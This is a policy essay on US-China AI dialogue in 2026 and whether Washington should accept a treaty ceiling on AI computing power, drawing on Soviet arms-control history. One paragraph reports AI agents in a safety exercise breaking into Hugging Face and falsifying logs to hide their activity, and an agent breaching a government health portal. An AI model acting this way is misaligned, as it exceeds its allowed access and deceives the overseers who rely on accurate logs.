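Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At the summit a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both set out in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that Beijing wrote "AI" and Washington "SI", and Beijing promised the next exchange "in" November and Washington "by" November. Neither announcement mentions a limit on what either country may build.

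The agenda for November was also modest. The social media account Yuyuan Tantian, which has ties to Chinese state television, listed three likely topics in *What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue*: how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

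It is uncertain whether that exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in November that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. But on 3 December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

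Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise would work. For now it is a spoken commitment that places the same very small burden on both countries.

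### What Beijing has said about limits

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days earlier, China's foreign ministry was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The ministry replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither statement covers whether Beijing would accept a ceiling.

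Chinese experts have been blunter. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected the calls by Amodei and Altman to slow down and said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. Gong's suspicion is understandable, since a general slowdown now would leave American companies ahead.

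But Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement. A ban on systems that neither country has finished would resemble the second zero of the 1987 INF Treaty, under which the United States gave up the right to build a class of missile it had not deployed. American companies would probably still give up more than Chinese ones, because they seem to be closer to building such systems.

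### Applying the Soviet conditions

Few of the six conditions behind the Soviet cuts clearly hold for the United States today.

| Condition | Soviet cuts | United States and AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state could still deter an attack by other means | All four | Yes |
| The leader cared more about better relations than about the lead | All four | No |
| The leader could win over, bypass or overrule opponents at home | All four | Untested |
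| The rival gave up a weapon that the state feared | Some | Not on offer |
| Inspectors could check that both sides complied | Some | Partly, for chips |
| The state urgently needed to save money | Some | No |

The second condition depends heavily on who is president. Trump has two years left in office, and none of his statements suggests that he would trade the lead for better relations. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump is comfortable with talks only because he is confident in the lead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But a new leader can change policy quickly, as Gorbachev did within two years of taking office.

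### Does surplus computing power add security?

American nuclear weapons would deter a Chinese attack whatever happened to American data centres, so the first condition is easy to meet. But although nuclear weapons also made the Soviet lead in tanks less useful, they do not similarly reduce the value of surplus computing power. A company or government with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model to look for flaws in software.

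Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He is partly right, because if American models can find a flaw months before Chinese ones can, defenders have time to fix it. A ceiling that removed the lead would also remove that time. But this benefit comes from the lead in models, and a fivefold lead in chips seems to have produced a model lead of only months.

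The lead also brings a danger, because more computing power lets a company run more autonomous agents, which can break into other systems. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these breached Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to use the incident channel to convince Beijing that the attack was an accident.

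### What China could offer

China has no AI system that frightens American leaders the way the Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders, or at least it has not offered to give one up.

China also has other leverage. It dominates the supply of rare earths and had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American manufacturers need these minerals, so Washington would make some concessions for a secure supply. But it could offer lower tariffs or looser export controls, which would be much smaller concessions than giving up its lead in AI.

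Military drones would be a closer match. China leads in making them, so a treaty that covered both drones and computing power would require each country to cut where it was ahead. The Warsaw Pact proposed a similar trade in 1989. This treaty would be hard to write because China's drone factories also supply civilian customers, and Washington could not easily tell how quickly those factories could switch to military production.

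China could also offer to stop catching up. Washington has little reason to make concessions in return if it thinks Chinese companies are many years behind. But if it expects them to draw level within a year, an equal ceiling would take away only a lead that it was about to lose anyway. A narrower gap should therefore make Washington more willing to accept limits, unless it thinks one final push would put it too far ahead for China to catch up. NATO's missiles seem to have made Moscow more willing to accept limits in a similar way once they were in place.

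China would probably want concessions too. It has long asked for an end to American chip controls. If it made this a condition, the United States would have to cut its computing power while helping China increase its own.

### A lead that earns money

AI chips keep earning revenue after they are installed, unlike Soviet missiles and tanks, because companies sell access to the models that run on them. Nvidia also makes large profits from selling the chips. A treaty ceiling would restrict businesses that investors expect to keep growing. Niall Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years, and companies would lose part of that money if a treaty left their new data centres idle.

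The same spending could become a burden if revenue fell short. Companies that had borrowed heavily to keep up with one another might then welcome a rule that let them all stop, though none of this had happened by late 2026. The United States was in a similar position in 1921, when it offered to scrap half-built battleships that Congress was reluctant to fund.

Some of the burdens of the American lead in AI fall on voters. According to figures collected by Niall Ferguson, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. This opposition gives politicians a reason to slow construction, though blocking American data centres does not limit China.

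### Checking compliance

As Charles Ferguson points out, a government could hide software and data. But the INF Treaty worked without tracking warheads or guidance systems, because it limited missiles and launchers, which were larger and harder to hide.

Chips in large clusters are the nearest equivalent to the missiles and tanks that inspectors counted under the INF and CFE treaties. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they found at declared sites. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, since the same hardware can train models and run commercial services. A limit on total chips would therefore be easier to check than a limit on training, but it would cost American companies more.

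Countries could also evade a limit that covered only the chips on their territory. Before the CFE count, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons beyond the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. Companies could similarly send chips to a third country or rent them there. A treaty would need to count computing power by who controls it and use a baseline date from before the negotiations began.

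The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to check. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether a person would approve its next strike. The same drone could require approval in peacetime and strike without it after a change in its settings.

### Companies and marshals

Gorbachev could dismiss his defence minister and keep his chief of staff out of a meeting, but an American president has no such power over the head of a private company. Companies can also sue, lobby Congress and fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year, with support from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Politico, as cited by Niall Ferguson, opposition from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, led Trump to postpone even a voluntary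 review of new models. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

But the government can overrule companies on issues it treats as matters of national security. It already stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, which costs the company money. It could in principle use similar powers to limit what American companies build at home, although Congress or the courts might object.

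A president who wanted limits would also have allies that Gorbachev lacked. Gorbachev's marshals opposed the SS-23 concession, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slower pace. They also say that they slowed their own development in 2026, which Altman said had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Their requests deserve some caution, because a rule that slows everyone protects whoever is in front. They have also not asked for a ceiling that would bring American companies down to China's level.

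Public opinion would help too. In a poll that Niall Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans said AI needed regulation, including almost 80 percent of Trump's voters. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development. However, the poll did not include a question about an unequal treaty with China, and people who support regulation in general would not necessarily support one.

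### The case for accepting

The best argument for an unequal limit is that the United States might gain from it even if China gave up nothing of value. If advanced AI could escape its developers' control, part of the American lead is a threat to Americans, and reducing it makes them safer. Soviet leaders did not have this reason to give up their SS-20 missiles, because they did not worry that the missiles would launch themselves.

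Let *L* be what the United States would lose by giving up its lead, *D* the damage from an AI disaster, and *p* the amount by which the treaty lowers the chance of one. On this argument, the treaty is worth accepting if *p* × *D* is greater than *L*. If a disaster would be 50 times as bad as losing the lead, the treaty has to lower the chance of one by more than two percentage points. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to a tenth of a point.

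The size of China's cut affects the inequality only through *p*, because a treaty that stopped American companies but let Chinese ones continue would do less to prevent a disaster. Someone who accepts this reasoning should care whether China is bound by the same ceiling, but hardly at all about which country had to cut more to reach it. They should also prefer a treaty to stopping alone, since a Chinese accident could harm Americans too.

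China could make the same calculation, and it would lose less under an equal ceiling. So far its experts do not seem convinced that the danger is large enough to justify slowing down. Much of the disagreement within the United States is also about *p* and *D*. Amodei and Altman think the danger justifies slowing down, while Trump calls the technology almost completely good.

### The case for refusing

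The best argument against accepting such limits is that the United States would give up a real and growing advantage to deal with a danger that nobody can measure. Two conditions that made the Soviet cuts easier are missing. The American lead in AI earns money, and the United States is not falling behind in the rest of its competition with China as the Soviet Union was with the West. Waiting also seems to have little downside, since a larger lead would give American negotiators more to trade later.

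Inspections of AI limits would probably be less reliable than those under the INF Treaty. If China cheated, it could gain an advantage that the United States would struggle to overcome, especially if AI can speed up its own development. On this view, the United States should use computing power to make its own systems safe, and limit talks with China to sharing test methods and reporting accidents.

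This argument is weaker if accidents get worse as models improve. Waiting does little harm only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and Washington becomes less inclined to give up its lead as that lead grows. The Soviet Union kept its lead in tanks through 15 years of talks and gave it up shortly before its alliance collapsed, when it could get little in return.

### What a treaty can't destroy

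To rebuild the missiles it destroyed, the Soviet Union would have needed factories, money and flight tests that other countries could see. A country that scraps its AI chips still has engineers who know how to train a model. It may also have copies of the finished models, which fit on ordinary storage devices. No inspector could confirm that a company had deleted every copy.

Research also weakens a fixed ceiling on computing power over time. If researchers halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, then after three years the ceiling would allow a model that would have required eight times the limit when the treaty began. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by restricting the research itself, but inspectors can't count ideas, and a ban on publishing them would be far more intrusive than anything in the Soviet treaties.

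A cut would be less risky for the United States because American companies would still know how to build frontier models if the treaty failed, and would probably rebuild faster than Chinese ones. But Beijing would find the cut less reassuring for the same reason. It would be more like the Soviet Union moving tanks beyond the Urals, where they could be brought back, than destroying missiles under the INF treaty.
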